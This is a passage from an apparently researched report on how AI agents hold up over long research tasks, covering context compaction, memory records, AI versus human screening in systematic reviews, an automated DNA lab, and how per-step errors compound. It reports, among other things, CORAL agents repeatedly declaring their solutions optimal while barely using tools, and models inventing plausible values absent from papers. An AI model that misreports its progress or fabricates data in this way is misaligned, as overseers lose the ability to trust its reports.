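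Clearing an agent's context also leaves its files unchanged. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *SlopCodeBench* that code can pass all its tests and still become steadily harder to extend. An agent that starts afresh on such code still has to deal with that difficulty, as a human programmer would after a break.

Whether an AI agent recovers from its mistakes depends a lot on the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) draws on failed runs of 20 to 200 steps in which people had marked the first mistake. Coding agents generally didn't recognize their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. Agents operating ordinary computer programs often recognized that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback. Research includes both kinds of work. A crashed script is obvious within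 seconds, but a bad assumption in the analysis may go unnoticed until someone tries to repeat the result.

Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task by repeating it, whereas the models they tested got worse. An agent can benefit from good examples in its record, but it loses that benefit when the harness clears the record.

### Have newer models outgrown these faults?

There is a good case that newer AI systems have largely overcome this decline. The steepest declines in the running-total task came from models that answered immediately, and research agents now normally reason before they act. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could process in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models managed no more than six without written reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. They say their findings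 describe current models and might change with further training. Coding agents have since taken on much longer jobs, and the length of task they complete unsupervised is doubling roughly every six months, according to figures cited in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.

The evidence that thinking prevents self-conditioning is narrow, though. It comes from one family of models doing additions for 100 turns. GPT-5's result concerns a single long answer, so there were no earlier answers whose errors could affect it. Deleting old reasoning from the record also doesn't correct errors in files or notes that an agent saves and rereads days later.

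Papers published in 2026 still report agents that stop too early, work from outdated files or fail to recognize their mistakes. Publication lags behind model releases, so some of these findings may concern models from 2025. The numbers from Sinha, Chung, Qiu and their colleagues are for 2025 models and can't serve as estimates for the models of late 2026. Newer models probably decline less on simple, explicit steps, but we don't know how much they still decline over several days of research. Some of the improvement may also come from the software around the model, called the harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

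Measuring the decline properly requires changing one thing at a time. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) comes close, with 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. Agents work through all the rounds in one continuous session, and also attempt each round separately, starting from a correct version of the code. If an agent fails round ten only in the continuous session, the cause could be the long record of the session or the agent's own faulty code from round nine. Researchers could help separate these causes by giving the faulty code to a fresh copy of the agent without the record. If the copy succeeded, the record probably caused the failure, but if it failed in the same way, the code would be the more likely cause.

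## How well does an AI system retain what it has learned during a project?

An agent can draw on three sources of information: the model's weights, the context window, and records outside the model, such as notes, logs and databases. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses the same division. Each source loses information in a different way.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training, including programming languages and much of the published literature. This knowledge is broad but inexact, so a model can explain a well-known paper and still misquote a number from it. The weights may hold the general fact that high learning rates tend to make training unstable, but they stay fixed during a project, so they can't record that a rate of 0.006 failed earlier in the project.

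The context window holds the project's text word for word, as long as it fits. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). The text in the window is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

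Records stored outside the model preserve text exactly for as long as the files exist, and any number of agents can read them. They can still be incomplete. For example, an experiment log usually has the settings and the score, but often not the reason for trying those settings.

### Finding things in a long context

A model may not make good use of the text in its context window. In the simplest test of this, called needle in a haystack, the model has to retrieve a fact from one sentence inserted into a long, unrelated text. Harder tests require more than one fact. RULER, for example, includes tasks with several needles and tasks in which the model has to track a variable through a chain of changes. BABILong scatters short statements through the text of a book. To work out where an apple is, a model might have to find a sentence where Mary picks it up and another, hundreds of pages later,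 where she walks into the kitchen.

Developers now often report an eight-needle test called MRCR. It puts eight answers to near-identical requests into a long conversation and asks for a particular one, such as the fifth, so the model has to tell similar passages apart and keep track of their order. OpenAI's scores for four of its 2026 models show how quickly results have changed at the longest lengths:

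| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The figures for the two newer models come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the older two come from a copy of an earlier OpenAI table on CodingFleet. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so it lost about a quarter of its accuracy over the full range of text lengths. GPT-6 Astra showed almost no such decline on this test.

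Newer models do not always retain information better. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%, though it was better at programming, according to figures from Anthropic's system card on AllThings.How.

AI models find it harder to combine facts from a long text than to find a single fact. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares questions that need one piece of evidence with questions that need two, in texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). In the longest texts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on questions that needed one piece and 93% on those that needed two, while GPT-5 scored 94% and 81%. Those models are no longer the newest, but *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long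 Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several 2026 models. Its synthetic tasks were all 128,000 tokens long. Many leading models did well on the easier tasks, but performance fell sharply as the questions became more complicated.

A current model can probably find a single fact in a project's records, such as the score from run 212. Checking whether anyone has already tried an idea, perhaps under another name, is a different task, because the answer may be that nobody has. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, searchable text helped models that read a document in one go, but it did not solve the problems of tracking a whole set of items or declining to answer when the evidence was missing.

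### What happens when the window fills

The usual remedy for a limited context window is compaction, which replaces a long working record with a summary so that the agent can continue. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the harness prompts the model to summarize everything needed to continue once the remaining space falls below a threshold. The harness then starts a new context with that summary and the last few turns in full. Agent systems often compact well before the window is full because accuracy tends to decline as the context grows, according to *Slipstream* (2026).

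Summarizing typically removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and two runs may keep different information, as *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that an agent can't detect a mistake in the summary from the summary alone.

An agent can also write handover notes as it works, in files that outlast any one context window. OpenAI is introducing a version of this for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding product. The company acknowledges that each compaction can omit why a fix failed, so Astra keeps running notes and can search earlier context windows for details missing from the notes.

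The most drastic option is to discard the conversation and restart the agent with a fresh context built from the files and a short brief. This also removes the agent's earlier mistakes from its context, which matters if the model is prone to self-conditioning. The agent can then rely only on the brief and whatever else it can open.

### One failed learning rate

An invented example shows what repeated compaction can do to a finding. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's weights, and a warm-up is an opening period in which that rate rises gradually. Suppose an agent tries a learning rate of 0.006 with a 100-step warm-up, and training breaks down in two of three runs. On the third day, the agent lengthens the warm-up to 1,000 steps for reasons unrelated to those failures.

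| | The finding vanishes | The finding becomes too certain |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.006 with 100-step warm-up: two of three runs broke down | The same |
| After the first compaction | Tuned the learning rate, best so far 0.003 | 0.006 breaks down, use 0.003 |
| After the second compaction | Learning rate is 0.003 | Rates above 0.003 don't work |
| Result | The agent tests 0.006 again under the old conditions | The agent never tests 0.006 with the longer warm-up |

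When the agent compacts its context again, it summarizes the previous summary and the work since then, as *RECAP* (2026) describes. The original log is no longer in its context, so the agent can't discover that one run succeeded or that the warm-up was short unless the harness lets it reopen the log. Repeating the test wastes some computing time, but the false rule could do more harm, since it may keep the agent from trying the best setting for the rest of the project.

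Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined how often real summaries contain unsupported statements. They took 667 summaries that the agent program OpenClaw produced while working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and office apps. A separate model judged whether each of the 26,881 entries in these summaries had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source, compared with 21% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-do items. These figures are upper limits, because the judging model tended to be strict.

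If research summaries are similar, they would usually preserve the number 0.006, and the greater risk of error would be in the conclusion attached to it. Min and Chen's method could also miss errors like those in the table, because it counts an entry copied from a faulty earlier summary as having a source.

A to-do item can be correct without a source, since plans rarely appear in tool outputs. But the agent treats plans and established facts alike. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries. That doesn't prove the entries caused the failures, because agents follow summaries in successful runs too. When Min and Chen automatically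 deleted the unsupported entries, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark, so the causal effect seems real but fairly small.

### Experiments that change only the memory

Min and Chen also ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with different ways of handling its history. It completed 84.1% of the AppWorld test tasks with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% when the harness kept only the most recent material. With summaries it also needed 18.6 steps on average, up from 12.1 with its full history, which suggests it was redoing some work.

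Belcak and colleagues found much smaller losses. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, mostly in programming and information search, and forced compaction at various points between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. They also had the models write a new summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults, Opus 4.5 stayed at about 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

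These results suggest that compaction does not ruin an agent's work, but the tasks were short compared with a research project. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Sol typically needed 18,000 tokens for a SWE-bench task, so many attempts at the looser settings would never have triggered a compaction. The code also preserves much of the progress on such tasks, whereas a failed hypothesis leaves no record unless someone writes it down.

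A model's performance can depend heavily on how its harness handles history. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' default harness and 99.9% with one designed by OpenAI. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. It also cost less to run ($19,000 compared with $26,000).

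### Stateless agents on research tasks

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the fresh-context approach on optimization problems with budgets of up to a billion tokens. In the paper's system, SLA, no agent carries its conversation from one call to the next. The harness stores every candidate program with its measured result. An agent called the Advisor reads a summary of the results so far and assigns each of several Workers a specific experiment. A Worker receives the task description, its assignment, its current program and the outcome of its last trial, but none of the wider history.

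The summary separates ideas that ran but brought no improvement from ideas that crashed. This helps prevent false certainty like that in the learning-rate example, because a programming error isn't counted as evidence against an idea.

On one task, agents had to make a kernel, a small program for heavy computation, run in as few processor cycles as possible. Over three runs of a billion tokens each, SLA reached an average of 1,112 cycles, compared with 1,276 for SwarmResearch, the best of three rival systems. SLA matched SwarmResearch's final average after 67.9 million tokens, while SwarmResearch needed 986.3 million, 14.5 times as many.

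SLA's advantage took longer to appear on FrontierSWE, a set of large programming projects. On all four projects tested, it was behind the strongest rival at 175 million tokens and ahead at 700 million. When translating a system from the language Dart into Haskell, it trailed 15 points to 27, then finished ahead 45 to 39. On another project it won by less than one point. Each system ran only once per project, so chance could easily explain a gap that small.

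The rival systems differ from SLA in more than memory, particularly in how they choose experiments, so Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They saved SLA's full state partway through a run and resumed from there with one feature changed. On the kernel task, letting Workers read the entire record and each other's programs reduced progress over the next 100 million tokens by 43% from one starting point and 17% from another. The 17% reduction was well within the variation between runs. But in a single full-length run, the system with unrestricted Workers finished 224 cycles behind the normal version.

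Progress also slowed, by 23% and 69% from the same two points, when the Advisor was given the complete record to search for itself, with no prepared summary. An agent with access to everything can therefore do worse than one with a short, relevant selection.

All these variations started each agent afresh and differed in what they put in the new context, so they don't show whether discarding the conversation is better than keeping it. One of the rival runs shows how keeping it can go wrong. In CORAL, a system whose agents resume their old conversations after a restart, the last improvement on a kernel task came at 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and they used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

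### Recording lessons as well as results

SLA works on problems with an automatic score. Research that ends in a paper also needs a record of its hypotheses and how strongly the evidence supports them. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) keeps this record in a central file that lists each hypothesis, the tests it must pass, links to the evidence, and the hypotheses that failed. The file records the date and author of every change, and later stages of the project read it instead of relying on an old conversation.

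Woo and colleagues ran YouRA on ten machine learning tasks, each requiring a complete paper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, YouRA's papers averaged 5.05 out of 10, compared with 4.42 and 3.88 for two other systems. Removing the central file or any of three other components lowered the score. However, the scores came from AI judges and varied by about a point from task to task.

In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store the original record of each experiment with a lesson drawn from it. The lesson must include the finding, the conditions under which it holds, and its implications for future experiments. For the failed learning rate, the conditions would include the 100-step warm-up, so an agent that later used 1,000 steps would have a reason to test 0.006 again. When the stored lessons don't settle a question, the agent runs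 a small experiment before committing to a large one.

On 25 machine learning topics, this system scored 0.674 overall, compared with 0.596 for the best alternative, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. Its code was slightly worse, and most of the gain came from analyzing results, where its score rose from 0.442 to 0.582. Better records of past experiments should help in roughly this area, though the small trial experiments may account for part of the gain.

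### How this compares with human memory

Besides keeping exact logs, a harness can copy the complete state of a project with almost no effort. Zhang and colleagues restarted SLA several times from the same point to test different designs, and ran up to 15 Workers at once from the same stored results. Fifteen people joining a project would each need weeks to catch up, and each would remember what they heard differently.

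People have the advantage in skills that build up with practice, like the intuitions of the NanoGPT speedrun contributors. Some of this skill can be written down, as in Wei and colleagues' lessons, but an agent has to find and read a note each time it needs it, whereas practice changes how a researcher sees the problem.

### Is continual learning the missing piece?

Some researchers think the main limit on today's AI systems is the lack of continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from its experience in use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learned in training is an approximation that it needs to keep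 revising. The argument is especially strong for research, because a new project deals with facts that were in no model's training data.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model already knew. Sutton calls it "totally curable". DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* reports that Google researchers have proposed alternating between use and a "sleep" phase, which transfers recent information into newly added parts of the model and leaves the existing weights unchanged. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a small model wrote its own training notes, updated its weights and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. The result shows that the mechanism can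 work, though solving puzzles is very different from carrying out a research project. Such updating would also make safety testing harder, since a model could change after its developer had tested it.

The opposing view is that records and long contexts are enough. Belcak and colleagues draw an analogy to the theory of computation, where a machine that reads a limited amount at a time can still compute anything computable, as long as it has somewhere to write. They accept that summaries alone aren't enough. In their example, an agent tosses a coin repeatedly and must later report any particular toss. If a summary can have at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁰, possible summaries. There are 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 17,000 tosses, so some must share a summary, and the agent can't tell them apart. They propose saving every message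 and letting the agent search the archive.

This kind of selective reading worked well in their tests. The two models' accuracy was between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher when they looked up passages in files than when they took in a whole long text at once. These results, together with GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores, make it hard to argue that agents fail at long projects because they can't store or find facts.

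However, the argument from computation shows only that an agent with good records could in principle do the work, not that it would get better at it. After a billion tokens, SLA had a much faster kernel, but its Workers had the same weights as at the start and no more practice at writing kernels. Wei and colleagues' library of lessons starts empty for every new task, and they leave to future work whether lessons from one project help or mislead an agent on the next.

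## Do AI systems make fewer slips than people in repetitive research work?

A systematic review collects all the studies that meet fixed criteria on a question, such as whether a drug prevents infections after surgery, and often combines their results into one estimate. Reviewers search databases, screen thousands of titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full, and copy numbers from the eligible ones into a table. Screening takes about 30 to 40% of the time, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026). Because the work is dull and other people can check the results, systematic reviews are a fairly direct test of whether AI systems make fewer slips than people.

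Abstract screening also suits AI systems unusually well. Software can send each abstract to the model as a separate job, so the context doesn't grow. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026) points out that earlier decisions then have no influence on later ones, whereas people may gradually reinterpret the criteria as they read. Separate jobs also prevent self-conditioning and lost instructions, which are problems for agents on long jobs.

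### A test against pairs of human reviewers

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared otto-SR, a workflow built from language models, with graduate-level researchers working two to an item, as is usual. GPT-4.1 did the screening and o3-mini-high extracted the data, according to the project's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

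The screening test covered 32,357 records from five published reviews. The answer key was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener accepts, and specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener rejects. The first two columns below apply the measured rates to a hypothetical search that returns 10,000 records, 100 of them eligible.

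| | Two people | otto-SR | A lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 97.9% | 30% |
| Eligible studies missed, out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Ineligible records accepted, out of 9,900 | 188 | 208 | 6,930 |
| d′ | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The last column is for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026) cites earlier tests in which several openly available models, on lenient settings, found at least 95% of eligible studies but often had a specificity below 30%. Such a model misses fewer studies than the two people do, but only because it accepts most ineligible studies too. Its d′, which measures how well an observer tells signals from non-signals, is much lower than theirs. otto-SR has a higher d′ than the people, so greater leniency doesn't explain its result.

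The gap in data extraction was about as large. Across 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the people 79.7%. The answer key for extraction came from a blinded check of the data in the original reviews, which makes it more trustworthy than the key for screening.

If the original reviewers made a mistake, the screening key marks a screener wrong for getting that record right. Such mistakes do seem to happen. Cao's team also ran otto-SR on a complete issue of reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. Across these 12 reviews and 146,276 records, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. In the first version of the paper, the team counted a median of two studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. Some of the other additional studies may be newer than the original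 reviews, since the team was also updating them. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

Some disagreements with the answer key are differences of interpretation rather than slips. A researcher may overlook an eligible study because her attention wandered, or exclude it because she reads "adults" as excluding 17-year-olds. Both omissions lower the sensitivity score, but only the first is the kind of mistake people expect a tireless machine to avoid.

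In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao reports that the 12 Cochrane reviews took two days, at about 50 records a minute, and represent about 12 work-years of traditional work. Nobody timed people on the same reviews, and 12 work-years is roughly what 12 reviews usually take. Pairs of people also had to check every discrepancy afterward. The conference abstract and the first version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* both describe the performance as "superhuman", but the paper's revised abstract claims only "high performance". According to the project's page, the paper has not passed peer review.

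### Results with other models

A peer-reviewed study from 2025, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, had a similar result. It tested six models on abstracts from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a set of 800 records, the best sensitivity was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a human. The best precision, the share of accepted records that are truly eligible, was about the same, at 92.7% for a model and 91.1% for a human. The researchers used the same 800 records to choose the best combinations of model and instructions, so the top scores partly reflect that choice.

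The set was balanced between eligible and ineligible records, so precision is far higher than it would be in practice. Suppose a screener accepts every eligible record and 8% of the ineligible ones. With 400 of each, it accepts 400 eligible and 32 ineligible records, for a precision of 93%. In a search with 100 eligible records out of 10,000, the same screener accepts 100 eligible and 792 ineligible records, for a precision of 11%.

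Other studies from 2026 show how much the choice of model matters. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found between 90 and 100% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77 and 89%. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, so a model that missed two of them found only 90%. When screening full papers, Llama 3.1 took two to four minutes for each. The human reviewers' decisions were the answer key, so no model could have scored better than the reviewers.

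In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of eligible studies and Llama 4 Scout found 80%. The reviewers concluded that neither could safely exclude studies on its own. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* reports that, for a review of treatments for brittle bones, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that people finally selected and 96 that they did not. It had instructions to keep every "maybe", which is sensible when a field has few trials and missing one would be a serious problem.

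All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and some are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so their failures are weak evidence of what the newest models would miss. They do show that reading the last abstract as steadily as the first does not guarantee an AI system an advantage over people, because a model that misunderstands a criterion will keep misapplying it.

### Was tiredness the cause?

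*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists fatigue among the reasons people make mistakes in screening. That is plausible, but a total error rate can't confirm it. The people in Cao's study found about 82% of eligible studies. They might have found 82% throughout, or 92% in the first half and 72% in the second. Only the decline would suggest fatigue. A steady 82% could come from unfamiliarity with the topic, vague criteria or reading too fast from the beginning.

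To tell these apart, researchers would have to record the order and time of every decision and compare errors early and late in a session. They would also have to shuffle the records. Databases often list the newest papers first, and some screening software puts the most promising ones at the top, so the later records may be harder or contain fewer eligible studies. A second group could screen the same records in short sessions with breaks to test whether rest reduces the number of missed studies.

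Screening abstracts resembles the tasks that produce the vigilance decrement, so some decline in people's performance would be unsurprising. Copying numbers from tables is less like those tasks, but the gap between people and otto-SR was nearly as wide for that work.

A lower AI error rate doesn't show that tiredness caused the people's mistakes. If tiredness was the cause, a review team could close part of the gap with shorter shifts. If the cause was vague criteria, better instructions would help, and they would probably help the model too. Other repetitive tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, would need the same kind of test.

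### A week of laboratory work

Laboratory procedures also involve physical steps, during which people's hands may become less steady and their timing less exact. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its agents search the literature, design a procedure, write control code for the instruments and use the results to revise the procedure.

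In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking as DNA and read it back. The agents converted the text into 78 short strands, which the machines built, stored and sequenced. The cycle took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and people only had to refill the reagents. *Nature* published the final version of the research in November 2026. According to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, the cycle in that version took 11,382 hardware operations and again recovered the message exactly.

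The message was recovered exactly even though the machines made errors. In an earlier synthesis experiment, 2.35% of the DNA letters were missing, 0.25% were extra and 0.12% were wrong. Missing letters were also the main error in the storage run. Exact recovery was still possible because one letter in each eight-letter strand was reserved for error correction, and sequencing reads many copies of a strand.

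Wu and colleagues describe AutoDNA's results as matching those of human experts. This claim rests mostly on the average yield for each added letter, 97.7%, which they compare with a value another team published in 2022. No experts worked through the week-long procedure alongside the machines. The only direct comparison with manual work was a test for particular DNA sequences in eight samples, and both methods gave the same positives and negatives. Eight samples are very few for measuring slips, since someone who misclassified 2% of samples would still have an 85% chance of getting all eight right.

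The synthesis data do include errors by position, which would be useful to have for human screeners too. In a strand of eight letters, the share of correct additions was 94% for the first letter, about 99% for the next four, and between 95 and 97% for the last three. In a person's work, the drop at the end might be mistaken for fatigue. Wu and colleagues suspect that the missing letters result from clumping of the tiny magnetic beads that hold the DNA. One short strand can't establish a trend, but it shows why researchers need a control before they attribute a late decline to fatigue.

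It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the AI. Robotic arms and pipettes provide the physical precision, and a person who programmed the same robots would get the same precision. The agents contribute the planning and the code, where they can also make slips. In one experiment, the coding agent left out a step that transferred reagents, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission itself, using the descriptions of the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, adds that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results.

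Steady work can still lead to a wrong conclusion. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was the subject of a 2023 paper in *Nature* about making dozens of new materials in days. The paper was corrected after outside researchers raised questions, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026).

### Invented values and changing answers

AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. Suppose a paper gives the average blood pressure of its patients but not the standard deviation. A careless person might copy a number from the next row, while a language model might enter 12.4, a plausible value that appears nowhere in the paper. A checker can usually trace the copied number to its source, but the invented one has no source and may look more believable than the true value. One safeguard is to make the model quote the passage for each value,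 so that a simple program can check whether the passage appears in the paper.

Screening gives the model less room to make things up because the answer is only yes or no. But the model may answer differently when someone repeats the job. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change the pick when two tokens are almost equally probable. Every later token may then change too.

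In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. They ran each task five times and calculated its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures how predictable an agent is, not how capable.

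The Princeton team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the GAIA questions and on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A broader reliability score, which also covers reworded instructions, faulty tools and the agent's confidence in its own work, improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

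Inconsistency is less of a problem for researchers when failures are easy to spot. If a test can pick out a good run, running the agent several times and keeping the best result (best-of-k) solves most of the problem. But if an agent that succeeds 80% of the time must do a routine job five times without supervision, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding every time, assuming the runs are independent.

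Judging a single abstract is simpler than the tasks in either of these benchmarks, so models are probably more consistent at screening. Rabanser and colleagues also used just one harness per benchmark. Their study shows that agents are less consistent than their reputation suggests, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent, because the researchers didn't have people repeat the tasks. Two human reviewers often disagree, and one reviewer may disagree with her own decision from a month ago.

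### Two percent random, two percent systematic

Two extractors with the same error rate can distort a study's results by very different amounts. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug, a person and a model each copy every patient's final pain score, from 0 to 100, out of the clinics' forms. Each gets 2% of the scores wrong, by 50 points each time.

The person makes 20 random errors, ten in each group of patients, and they are too high as often as too low. The model's errors are systematic because one clinic's form lists the score from before treatment where the other forms list the final score, and the model copies that earlier score every time. That clinic had 20 patients, all of whom took the drug, and their pain scores were 50 points higher before treatment than after.

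Random errors partly cancel. Ten errors of 50 points typically add up to about 50 × √10, or 158 points, which is 0.32 points per patient in a group of 500. The difference between two such groups is off by about 0.32 × √2, or 0.45 points. The model's 20 errors each add 50 points to a score in the drug group, so they raise that group's average by 20 × 50 / 500, or 2 points.

| Patients in the trial | Typical distortion from random errors | Distortion from systematic errors |
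|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 points, in either direction | 2 points, against the drug |
| 100,000 | 0.045 points, in either direction | 2 points, against the drug |

More data makes random errors almost harmless but doesn't correct systematic ones. A larger trial with a systematic error is more misleading, because it has a narrower margin of error around the wrong answer. Similarly, a review whose screening misses 2% of eligible studies at random loses a little precision, but one that misses every study with an unfavorable result may reach the wrong conclusion.

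People make systematic errors too. A reviewer might misread a criterion at the start and apply it wrongly for a month, but others on the team will probably misread different things. An AI workflow typically applies one model and one set of instructions to the whole dataset, so a single misunderstanding affects every relevant record.

One advantage of systematic errors is that they are easier to repair. If 2% of records are wrong, a check of 50 random records has a 64% chance of finding at least one error, whether the person or the model made them. Finding one of the model's errors can lead straight to the odd form, and a single correction then fixes all 20, whereas finding one of the person's slips doesn't help locate the other 19.

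### Using a second reader

Systematic reviews traditionally use two readers because people tend to miss different things. If each reader independently misses 10% of eligible studies, and a study goes forward when either accepts it, the pair misses 1%. Running the same model twice protects less, because both runs will miss any study that the model consistently misreads. Adding a different model helps more, unless the two learned the same mistake from similar training data.

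Under an October 2026 protocol, *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, two people will first screen a random tenth of the records. The reviewers will use two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Think and Claude Sonnet 4.6 Thinking, to screen the rest only if each model agrees with the people on at least 90% of that sample and the two models agree with each other on at least 95%. People will settle disagreements and verify the models' output.

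These thresholds are a weak test when few records are eligible. If 2% of the records are eligible, a model that rejects everything agrees with the human reviewers 98% of the time, and two such models agree with each other completely. The group also plans to calculate sensitivity, which would reveal this problem, but the pass mark depends only on agreement.

Another option is to keep both people and add the model. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5 on full papers in orthopedics, in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*. In Cao's figures, the two people missed 18.3% of eligible studies and otto-SR missed 3.3%. If those misses were unrelated, accepting every study that either side accepted would miss only 0.6%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an abstract that omits a key detail is hard for both.

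## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

A wrong number in a systematic review usually affects only one row of a table, but a wrong step in a long proof, or in a program whose parts depend on one another, can invalidate everything built on it. If such a task is long enough, an agent may be almost certain to fail even if its error rate is low and doesn't rise as it works.

### Success as a power of the step rate

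The simplest model divides a task into n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and a single failure ruins the task, so the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms shows that the chance of success falls to a given rate s after n = ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, that is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps at which half of attempts succeed | Chance of completing 100 steps |
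|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that number. Raising the per-step success rate from 50% to 90% adds about six steps, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

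Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For a 50% chance of completing 1,024 steps, a model needs 99.93% accuracy on each step, and for 2,048 steps it needs 99.97%. That gain of 0.03 percentage points doubles the length of task the model can complete at the same success rate, but few benchmarks could detect it.

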